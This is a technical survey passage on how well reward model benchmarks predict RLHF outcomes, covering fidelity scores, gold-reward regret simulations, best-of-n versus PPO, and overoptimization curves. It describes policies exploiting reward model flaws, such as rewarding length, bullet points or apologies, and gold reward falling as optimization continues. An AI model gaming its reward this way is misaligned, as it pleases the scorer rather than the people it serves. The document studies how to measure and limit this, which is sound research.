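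The comparison somewhat favors CARB, because CARB and the outcome measures both test cultural knowledge, while M-RewardBench was built for something broader. The researchers also used GPT-4o both as a substitute for human annotators when checking CARB and as the grader of the policies on two of the three tests. A few very weak reward models may account for part of CARB's strong linear fit. For a developer who cares about cultural knowledge, CARB still looks like a much better guide than M-RewardBench.

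### Reward models that explain their verdicts

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, instead of returning a number. It can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it contains bullet points. A benchmark that checks only the verdict scores this as correct, but a policy trained with the reward model may learn to write bullet points.

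Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that scored almost the same on three benchmarks. They picked the preferred response 74.7% and 74.1% of the time on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, and were within a percentage point of each other on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train Qwen3-8B with PPO, with identical settings. The policy earned +1 if the reward model preferred its response to a fixed reference answer and −1 if not, and a length limit kept it from earning reward by writing longer answers. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on the downstream tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

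To measure the quality of the reasoning, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each item and then judge whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive points. Among its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had the wrong reasons 59% of the time and Qwen3-14B 40%. Their fidelity score is the share of all items with both a correct verdict and sound reasoning:

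$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons})$$

This gives 0.747 × 0.41 = 31% for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.60 = 44% for Qwen3-14B, although the two reward models have almost the same label accuracy.

Lai and colleagues then correlated both scores with the trained policies' average results on eight tests. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for label accuracy and 0.947 for fidelity. These figures apparently come from only seven reward models, RRM-32B and the six with published policy scores. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those six.

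| Benchmark | Label accuracy, all | Fidelity, all | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Label accuracy appears to fail mostly because of one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, label accuracy predicts the reinforcement learning results fairly well, and fidelity is only somewhat better. But developers need to avoid reward models like RRM-32B, and it ranked last on fidelity by a wide margin.

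Lai and colleagues have an interest in the result, since they propose both the score and a training method that optimizes it. Two of the seven reward models were trained with that method, and they produced the best policy in their size class. The score also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, although its judgments agreed well with human judgments on a small sample of 53 items. Fidelity seems useful as a warning sign, but the 0.947 result needs to be replicated by someone else with more reward models, preferably from several laboratories.

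Reasoning before a verdict can make a reward model more accurate without making it better for training. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the judges supplied the preferences for online DPO, those that answered immediately led to policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. A checkpoint from partway through a reasoning judge's training could also produce a better policy than the finished judge, even though the finished judge was more accurate.

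The reasoning judges were also trained by reinforcement learning, while the judges that answer immediately were trained by supervised learning, so reasoning itself may not explain the worse results. The larger judge that rated the policies also answers immediately and was trained by the same supervised method, so it may miss some of the same flaws as the judges that did better. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

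A bigger judge isn't always better for training either. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges in GRPO runs with everything else fixed. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its judgments. The other was a probe, a small classifier that takes the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model as input. Training with the probe produced the stronger policy and took less than a tenth of the judging time. However, GPT-4o labeled the responses used to train the probe and also graded the finished policies, which gave the probe an advantage unrelated to its size.

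## Measuring regret with a simulated true reward

Votes and test scores can rank trained policies, but they don't measure how good a policy would have been with a perfect reward model. Malik and colleagues' nine matched policies all scored about 60, so their reward models could all have been nearly perfect or all equally limited. To measure the loss from a faulty reward model, researchers need the true reward for every response, including those the policy produces late in training. Human judgments on that scale are too expensive, so researchers treat one reward model's scores as the truth. They call this model the gold reward, and it can score any response at no labeling cost.

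The setup comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues used a large gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They tracked the gold reward as they optimized policies against the smaller models. Simulation allows far larger samples than human voting. The main gold-reward study of benchmark accuracy used about 35 million reward scores for its best-of-n experiment alone.

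### Ten reward models, ninety pairs

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct ten times on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. Each time they flipped a different share of the labels, so that the worse response counted as the preferred one. The flips overlap as much as possible, so training sets with 5% and 15% of their labels flipped would disagree on only 10% of the pairs.

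Each of the ten reward models then served as the gold reward, with the other nine as the tested models, which gives 90 pairs. These pairs need only ten policies, because the policy optimized against a given reward model is the ideal one when that model is gold and the flawed one in the nine pairs where that model is tested. This saves a lot of training, but the 90 pairs are far from independent, since they come from only ten reward models and ten PPO runs.

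The starting policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wen and colleagues optimized it separately with best-of-n, sampling 1,280 responses per prompt, and with PPO, using no KL penalty. They tested the reward models and measured the policies on the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench. Accuracy in this study means agreement with the gold reward about which response is better, so it apparently doesn't depend on RewardBench's own labels.

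### The normalised drop ratio

Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimizing a policy against the tested reward model instead of the gold reward. To make it comparable across gold rewards with different scales, Wen and colleagues divide it by the range of gold rewards a policy could reach. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average gold reward of policy $\pi$, and consider every policy $\pi'$ within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy $\pi_0$:

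$$\text{policy regret} = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

Nobody can search through all those policies, and it is hard to make a training run stop at an exact KL divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore use a substitute that needs only three policies, the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the tested reward model, and $\pi^*$ the one optimized against the gold reward with the same settings. (A sentence below the formula in the paper swaps the two by mistake.)

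Suppose the starting policy has an average gold reward of 1.0, and the lowest and highest achievable values are −1.0 and 3.0. Optimizing against the gold reward reaches 3.0, while optimizing against the tested reward model reaches a gold reward of 2.5. The policy regret is (3.0 − 2.5)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.125. The NDR is (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75, meaning the tested reward model delivered three quarters of the possible improvement. If its policy had ended at 0.6, below the starting policy, the NDR would have been −0.2.

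Despite its name, a higher normalised drop ratio (NDR) means less regret. So when Wen and colleagues report a positive correlation between accuracy and policy regret, they mean that more accurate reward models have a higher NDR, and therefore less regret.

With PPO, the NDR also depends on how well the run against the gold reward went. If that run goes badly, the denominator shrinks and the NDR can exceed 1 or even become very large. Wen and colleagues saw more extreme values with PPO than with best-of-n.

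### How well accuracy predicted regret

| Relation between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Mean reciprocal rank is closely related to selection regret. For each gold reward, the policy from the most accurate of the nine tested reward models is ranked against the other eight policies. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2, and so on, and the score is the average across gold rewards. Picking at random would average 0.31, and always getting the second-best policy would give 0.5. Accuracy was a useful but unreliable way to choose a reward model.

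Wen and colleagues emphasize that reward models with similar accuracy often had quite different regret. They attribute PPO's weaker correlation to the algorithm, because best-of-n stays closer to the starting policy and is more stable.

The Spearman correlation for PPO also varied with the KL penalty. With the same ten reward models, it was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.50 at a coefficient of 0.01, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. Wen and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty makes accuracy more predictive. However, the main results give 0.610 for the same setting without a penalty, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If it comes from repeating the PPO runs, noise alone can shift the correlation by 0.13, and much of the penalty's apparent effect could be noise too.

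The mean reciprocal rank moved the other way, falling from 0.52 without a penalty to 0.38 with a penalty of 0.10, which is not much better than random choice. Someone who looked only at the correlation would prefer the higher penalty, even though it made the benchmark worse at identifying the best reward model.

### Which test items predicted regret

Because the gold reward can label any response, Wen and colleagues could rebuild the test set in many ways and see which version best predicted regret. The ± values below show how much the correlation varied across 64 draws of each new test set. They don't include the uncertainty from having only ten reward models, which is probably larger.

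**Prompt category.** For each prompt category, the table shows the Spearman correlation of its NDR with accuracy on the same category and with accuracy on the most predictive other category.

| Prompts on which the policy is measured | Best-of-n, same category | Best-of-n, best other category | PPO, same category | PPO, best other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 ± 0.08 | 0.68 ± 0.06 (hard chat) | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.06 (safety) |
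| Hard chat | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.66 ± 0.05 (safety) | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.58 ± 0.07 (safety) |
| Code | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 0.05 (safety) | 0.53 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.05 (safety) |
| Mathematics | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.08 (hard chat) | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.05 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.06 (hard chat) | 0.53 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.06 (hard chat) |

For best-of-n, mathematics accuracy was by far the best predictor of regret on mathematics prompts, but it barely predicted regret under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO, since every update changes the whole policy. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, so prompts can't affect each other.

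GPT-4o rewrote a growing share of the test prompts, either keeping the meaning or producing a new prompt of the same kind. Rewriting hardly affected the correlation for best-of-n, but the correlation for PPO fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts rose. The 0.610 correlation is therefore partly due to testing reward models on the same prompts used to measure the policies.

Test sets with responses from the policy being optimized did not consistently give higher correlations than test sets with other responses. For best-of-n, test sets with responses from a single language model gave correlations from 0.64 ± 0.04 to 0.70 ± 0.04, and the policy's own responses gave the lowest. For PPO, the range was 0.53 ± 0.04 to 0.65 ± 0.05, and the policy's own responses gave the highest. RewardBench's original mix of responses gave 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. This is a weak test of whether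 the policy's own responses work better, because the ten reward models differ only in random label noise, so none of them is likely to be especially bad at spotting one language model's mistakes.

**The quality of the responses** mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward and drew the preferred and rejected ones from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n regret, while pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted regret for PPO. PPO pushes the policy further, so more of the responses it trains on have high gold rewards, and the reward model has to tell those apart, which a benchmark of good answers and obvious failures doesn't test.

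With two responses per prompt, the correlation was 0.635 ± 0.039 for best-of-n and 0.642 ± 0.047 for PPO. With five responses and accuracy computed over all ten pairs, it rose to 0.656 ± 0.015 and 0.671 ± 0.018. The best alternative to accuracy, a rank coefficient called ξ, reached 0.677 ± 0.026 and 0.688 ± 0.026. These gains are small, but the correlation for accuracy also varied less than half as much from one draw to the next, which is probably the better argument for using more responses. Calibration error, which measures whether score gaps match the actual chance of being right, was a very poor predictor (0.173 ± 0.016 and 0.063 ± 0.014).

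Five responses also take more work to produce and label than two. With the total number of responses fixed, Wen and colleagues found that using more responses per prompt and fewer prompts was generally better, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They also simulated annotators who make mistakes, with the number of comparisons fixed. More responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n but brought no significant benefit for PPO. The gains for best-of-n diminished quickly when that number was small.

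### From accuracy to regret under Gaussian error

Accuracy and regret have an exact relationship in one simple case. Suppose the tested reward $r$ is the gold reward $r^*$ plus independent noise $z$, and both are normally distributed:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Optimization then favors responses with high gold reward, but also responses with lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that for a response with tested reward $c$, the expected gold reward is $d \cdot c$, where

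$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

We can call $d$ the retained share. If a policy gains one point of tested reward, $d$ points of it are real.

Accuracy depends on the same quantity. Take two responses to one prompt. Their difference in gold reward has variance $2\sigma_r^2$, their difference in tested reward has variance $2(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)$, and the correlation between the two differences is $\sqrt{d}$. The reward model is right whenever the differences have the same sign. We can write the gold difference as a multiple of $u$ and the tested difference as a multiple of $\sqrt{d}\,u + \sqrt{1-d}\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables. The point $(u, v)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs differ only if it lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos\sqrt{d}$, so the chance of an error is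 $2\arccos(\sqrt{d})/2\pi$. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\sqrt{d}}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

This is a standard result about normal variables. Wen and colleagues leave accuracy as an integral, which they describe as too complex to solve analytically, and compute the curve numerically.

The retained share differs from the NDR because it compares the gold reward of one policy with that policy's tested reward, while the NDR compares the gold rewards of two policies. In best-of-n with Gaussian error, selecting by the gold reward raises the expected gold reward by $m_n\sigma_r$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Selecting by the tested reward raises it by $d \cdot m_n\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$. Dividing the second gain by the first gives an NDR of $\sqrt{d}$ for any $n$.

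| Accuracy | Retained share $d$ | NDR for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At 75% accuracy the noise is as large as the signal, yet best-of-n still achieves 71% of the possible improvement. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% adds twice as much improvement as raising it from 80% to 90%. If real errors behaved like this noise, accuracy would determine the regret exactly.

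### Why real reward models depart from the formula

Under the Gaussian model, the gold reward always rises with the tested reward, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall, so they concluded that either their noise violated the assumptions or something else was also going wrong. They mainly suspect that optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

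Wen and colleagues also found pairs that didn't fit the expected curve. When the gold reward came from the model trained on unflipped labels, optimizing against the other models caused almost no decline in gold reward. When it came from the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward eventually declined for nearly every model tested, even though some of these pairs had similar accuracy to pairs that showed no decline.

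Swapping which of two reward models is treated as gold gives another sign that accuracy isn't enough. The swap can't change the accuracy, which depends only on how often the two models agree about pairs of responses. With Gaussian error, the NDR for best-of-n would stay about the same too. But in Wen and colleagues' data, the NDR shows no obvious symmetry under the swap, so the same accuracy goes with two different amounts of regret.

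The shape of the errors can matter a lot. Consider two hypothetical reward models with 90% accuracy. One has Gaussian error, so its NDR in best-of-n is 0.95 for any n. The other ranks responses perfectly, except that about one response in ten has a flaw, unrelated to its quality, that makes the reward model score it above every response without the flaw. If 80% of pairs contain no flawed response, the model ranks all of those pairs correctly and half of the rest, so its accuracy is also 90%. In best-of-n, it picks the best response if none of the n responses has the flaw, and otherwise does no better than a random choice. Its NDR is 0.80 at n = 2, 0.64 at n = 4 and 0.17 at n = 16.

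Errors like these occur among the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Kwa and colleagues on catastrophic failures when errors are heavy-tailed, with very large errors much more common than in a normal distribution. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) criticizes the usual comparison of average gold reward and average tested reward for a similar reason. Averages miss disagreements among high-reward responses, which affect training more, so the paper compares the full distributions of rewards.

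### Judging benchmark designs by overoptimization

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a gold reward to compare ways of building a benchmark. They worked with 14 existing reward models instead of flipping labels, and chose mathematics because correctness is a clear standard. A policy produced 1,024 responses to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a subset of the MATH test. They used a strong reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B, as the gold reward, and repeated the analysis with actual correctness in its place.

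Their measure, the degree of overoptimization γ, compares two curves fitted to the best-of-n results. Let $x$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $g(x)$ the tested reward of the selected responses and $f(x)$ their gold reward:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the end of the measured range. A γ of 0 means the tested reward gave an accurate picture of the gold reward throughout, so lower is better, unlike with the NDR. Measuring γ takes over 500,000 reward scores per reward model, too many for routine use. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a small benchmark that tracks it, and tried 16 designs.

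The table shows six of them for one policy, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, with γ based on actual correctness. Each figure is r², the squared Pearson correlation. The last column is calculated from the published scores of ten reward models and of the policies Kim and colleagues trained with them.

| Correct and wrong responses being compared | How the benchmark scores them | r² with γ | r² with policy score after PPO |
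|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution against one from GPT-4 without RLHF (as in RewardBench) | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Three styles of one correct and one wrong answer (as in RM-Bench) | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| One correct, one wrong from a randomly chosen model | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| One correct, nine wrong from various models | Correct one must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.67 |
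| Three correct, three wrong from various models | Every correct one must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| The same six responses | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The RewardBench-style design fails because the human solutions are short and the wrong answers are long, so a reward model can score well without checking the mathematics. One small reward model from OpenAssistant picked the human solution 95% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 20% when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in step-by-step form. In best-of-64 selection, 26% of the answers this model chose were correct, compared with 56% for the gold model, which had scored only 80% on the original pairs.

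Wrong answers from several language models also worked better than wrong answers from one. With a single model, r² with γ ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the model, compared with 0.82 for the random mix. Restyling one answer three times added little, probably because the versions contain the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found that the designs that matched γ most closely were not the best predictors of PPO results, and they warn against tuning a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. The warning is sensible, but there is little evidence that a closer match actually makes prediction worse. An r² of 0.83 or 0.74 corresponds to a correlation of 0.91 or 0.86, and ten policies are too few to separate the two. Those policies all scored between 26.0% and 30.2% on MATH500, where one percentage point is five problems. The eight designs with an r² above 0.65 for γ show no clear trend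 in how well they predict PPO results. A safer reading is that matching γ more closely helps up to a point and then stops helping.

The strong fit between γ and best-of-64 results on MATH500 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both measure selection on the same 500 problems. The fit with PPO results (r² above 0.7) is better evidence.

Outside mathematics, Kim and colleagues tested the design with three correct and three wrong responses on nine reward models, using best-of-16. For code, the design predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, its linear relationship with the results wasn't significant, although the Spearman correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

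### How far to trust a gold reward

Kim and colleagues ranked the 16 designs by r² with γ twice, once using the gold reward model and once using actual correctness. For the Mistral policy, the two rankings differ only by two swaps between neighboring designs. At least in mathematics, a strong gold reward model led to nearly the same conclusions about benchmark design as actual correctness did.

The simulation by Wen and colleagues is more artificial. Random flips weaken the training signal without biasing it. If the labels rate one response above another 80% of the time, flipping 15% of labels at random lowers that to 71%. With unlimited data, a reward model trained on the flipped labels would learn the same ranking. Real reward models have systematic errors, such as favoring length or confident claims, and optimization can exploit those much more effectively than random noise.

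Flipping also makes the ten reward models differ only in how noisy they are, so accuracy predicts regret more easily than it would among reward models that fail in different ways. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this with best-of-n experiments on reward models built from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and on reward models trained on different amounts of data. The correlation was significantly lower among the models trained on different amounts of data, possibly because their accuracies were so similar. They also compared publicly released reward models' RewardBench scores with their best-of-32 results on MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4o. The two were positively correlated, but reward models with similar accuracy again had varying results.

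Because the gold reward rotates, the tested reward model had cleaner training labels than the gold one in half of the 90 pairs. The simulation still counts every disagreement in those pairs as the tested model's error. This is a fair way to study how disagreement leads to regret, but it poorly imitates a reward model that falls short of human judgment.

All ten main reward models also come from the same language model, so they started with the same knowledge and blind spots. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct can't detect a subtle factual error, neither the gold nor the tested reward model is likely to penalize it, and the simulation records no regret. Gao and colleagues also note that results may not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. Using a gold model much larger than the tested ones reduces the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*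 used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences and tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, which makes the tested models noisier but doesn't reproduce any bias the annotators share.

The policy in Wen and colleagues' main experiments also shares a base model with the reward models, so the experiments can't show the effect of the mismatch between policy and reward model that Malik and colleagues blamed for their most unexpectedly poor results. The correlations of 0.753 and 0.610 may therefore be higher than a developer choosing among unrelated reward models should expect. The comparisons between test sets are probably more reliable than these absolute figures, because every version of the test set was used with the same reward models and policies.

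## Whether best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning results

Once a pool of responses has been graded, testing another reward model with best-of-n takes minutes, whereas Malik and colleagues used 768 GPU hours for each PPO run. Best-of-n could replace PPO as a test if the reward models that pick good responses also trained good policies.

One reasonable argument for using best-of-n in place of reinforcement learning is that PPO can be unstable, so a bad policy may be the fault of the training run and not the reward model. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) used best-of-n to separate the quality of the reward model from the optimization process. Kim and colleagues also found fair agreement between the methods. Their measure of overoptimization, which is based on best-of-n, explained over 70% of the variation in PPO results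 across ten reward models. But in the simulation with flipped labels, accuracy predicted regret less well for PPO than for best-of-n (0.610 against 0.753), and in Malik and colleagues' study, policies trained with the three reward models that did best at best-of-n selection were weak.

### Order and size of the scores

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both reweight the starting policy's responses, according to the theoretical work cited in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026). The weights are very different, though. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's responses to a prompt that score below response $y$. With no ties, best-of-n gives the response a probability of

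$$\pi_n(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\cdot n\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

while the policy that maximizes the PPO objective gives it

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\cdot \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

$F$ depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves best-of-n unchanged. In the second formula, however, multiplying every score by ten raises $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ to the tenth power.

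Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, while the optimal policy for the PPO objective weights responses exponentially by reward and has no such limit. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a flaw that earns it half a point more than the others, which all score the same. Best-of-16 selects a flawed response 0.16% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the flaw by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so 69% of its responses are flawed. A real run may stop well short of this optimum, and the policy has to produce the flaw at least once before training can reinforce it.

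*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real flaw of this kind. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A small best-of-n pool of responses from a policy that seldom apologizes would hardly reveal this flaw.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, since it picks the best response in the set. But in RLHF, the same reward model can do worse than a less accurate one if its scores vary too little.

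### Distance from the starting policy

The weights for best-of-n also determine how far it moves the policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor $nF^{n-1}$ over the selected responses. For a selected response, $F$ behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that number averages −1/n. Therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

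The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat.

| n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n doesn't include the reward model, so best-of-16 moves the policy 1.84 nats whichever reward model is used, or somewhat less if there are ties. In reinforcement learning, two reward models can move the policy very different distances in the same number of steps.

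Reinforcement learning often moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, most PPO runs stayed below a KL divergence of 150, while best-of-n reached 8.4 nats at n = 12,500. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours, so best-of-n needs little compute only at smaller n. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion responses per prompt.

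However, these figures exaggerate the difference in optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in gold reward. Policy changes unrelated to the reward can also add to the divergence, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

Another way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning is to count how many samples would match a training run. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) did this for a task where the model writes code to draw a described picture. Even with a perfect selector, an early checkpoint would have needed about a million candidates to match the benefit of 1,000 training steps, though this estimate extends fitted lines far beyond the data. The paper cites earlier work in mathematics where 100 to 1,000 samples were enough. *How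 Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites a study of an image model by Wang and Ying, who found that reinforcement learning's advantage over best-of-n shrank or reversed when n was large. The share of a planned training run that best-of-16 can stand in for therefore depends a lot on the task.

### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues' 2022 study remains the standard reference on how gold reward rises and falls under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They used policies built on GPT-3 and a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, and they tested reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

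One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked a rambling answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results on single prompts are erratic like this, and the gold reward model can be wrong too. The gold reward follows a smooth curve when averaged over many prompts.

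Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence (not the retained share from the Gaussian model), and $R$ the average gold reward. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy has $R = 0$, and scaled them so that the gold reward has a variance of one. The curves that fit best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

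Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly the gold reward rises with distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly overoptimization cancels the gains. Neither $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The second curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$, with a gold reward of $\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2/4\beta_{\text{bon}}$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the first expression as the maximum score.) Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$, with a gold reward of $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ times that distance.

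The paper shows the coefficients only in graphs, so the values in this example are invented. With $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or n ≈ 147. With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 0.6$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.24$, the gold reward for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.08 when $d = 4.48$, or about 20 nats. If training continues to 148 nats, the gain is gone. In this example, as in Gao and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning has a higher peak than best-of-n and reaches it at a larger KL.

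Comparing two reward models at small values of n can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose reward model G has the best-of-n coefficients above, and H has $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 0.9$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.2$.

| n | Gold reward with G | Gold reward with H |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

G would do better in a best-of-16 study, although H is better for any n above 147. At small n, the result depends mostly on $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ for reward models of every size, so the differences between those models came from $\beta_{\text{RL}}$. The two methods did not conflict in their experiments because larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ under both. This pattern may not hold for reward models from different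 developers.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* later reproduced the results qualitatively with open models. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes the decline under best-of-n to reward model errors in the tail of the response distribution. *RePO* (2025) adapts the analysis to training directly on preference pairs, replacing KL divergence with the reward margin between the two responses, and gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4. The rise and fall thus seems fairly general, but the coefficients depend on the reward model and its training data, so developers can't use the 2022 values to forecast where a new run will peak.

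### Similar selectors, different training runs

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide a clear case of a difference that appeared under PPO but not under best-of-n. They trained reward models on MultiPref, in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Three of the models were baselines. Two were Bradley-Terry models, one fitted to the share of annotators who preferred each response (soft labels) and the other to the majority vote (hard labels). The third was a Gaussian model that predicted an average reward and a variance for each response.

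All three reward models used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as their base. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the gold reward came from UltraRM-13b. For best-of-n, the policy produced 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and n ranged from 1 to 64. For PPO, Fang and colleagues trained on 20,000 samples from another preference dataset with a KL coefficient of 0.02, then measured the policies on the same 500 prompts.

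| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | Similar | No rapid decline |
| Bradley-Terry, hard labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | Similar | Rapid decline |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | Similar | Rapid decline |

The reward model that held up under PPO ranks last on RewardBench and first on PPE's votes. This could easily be luck, because there are three reward models and the gaps between them on PPE are about two points.

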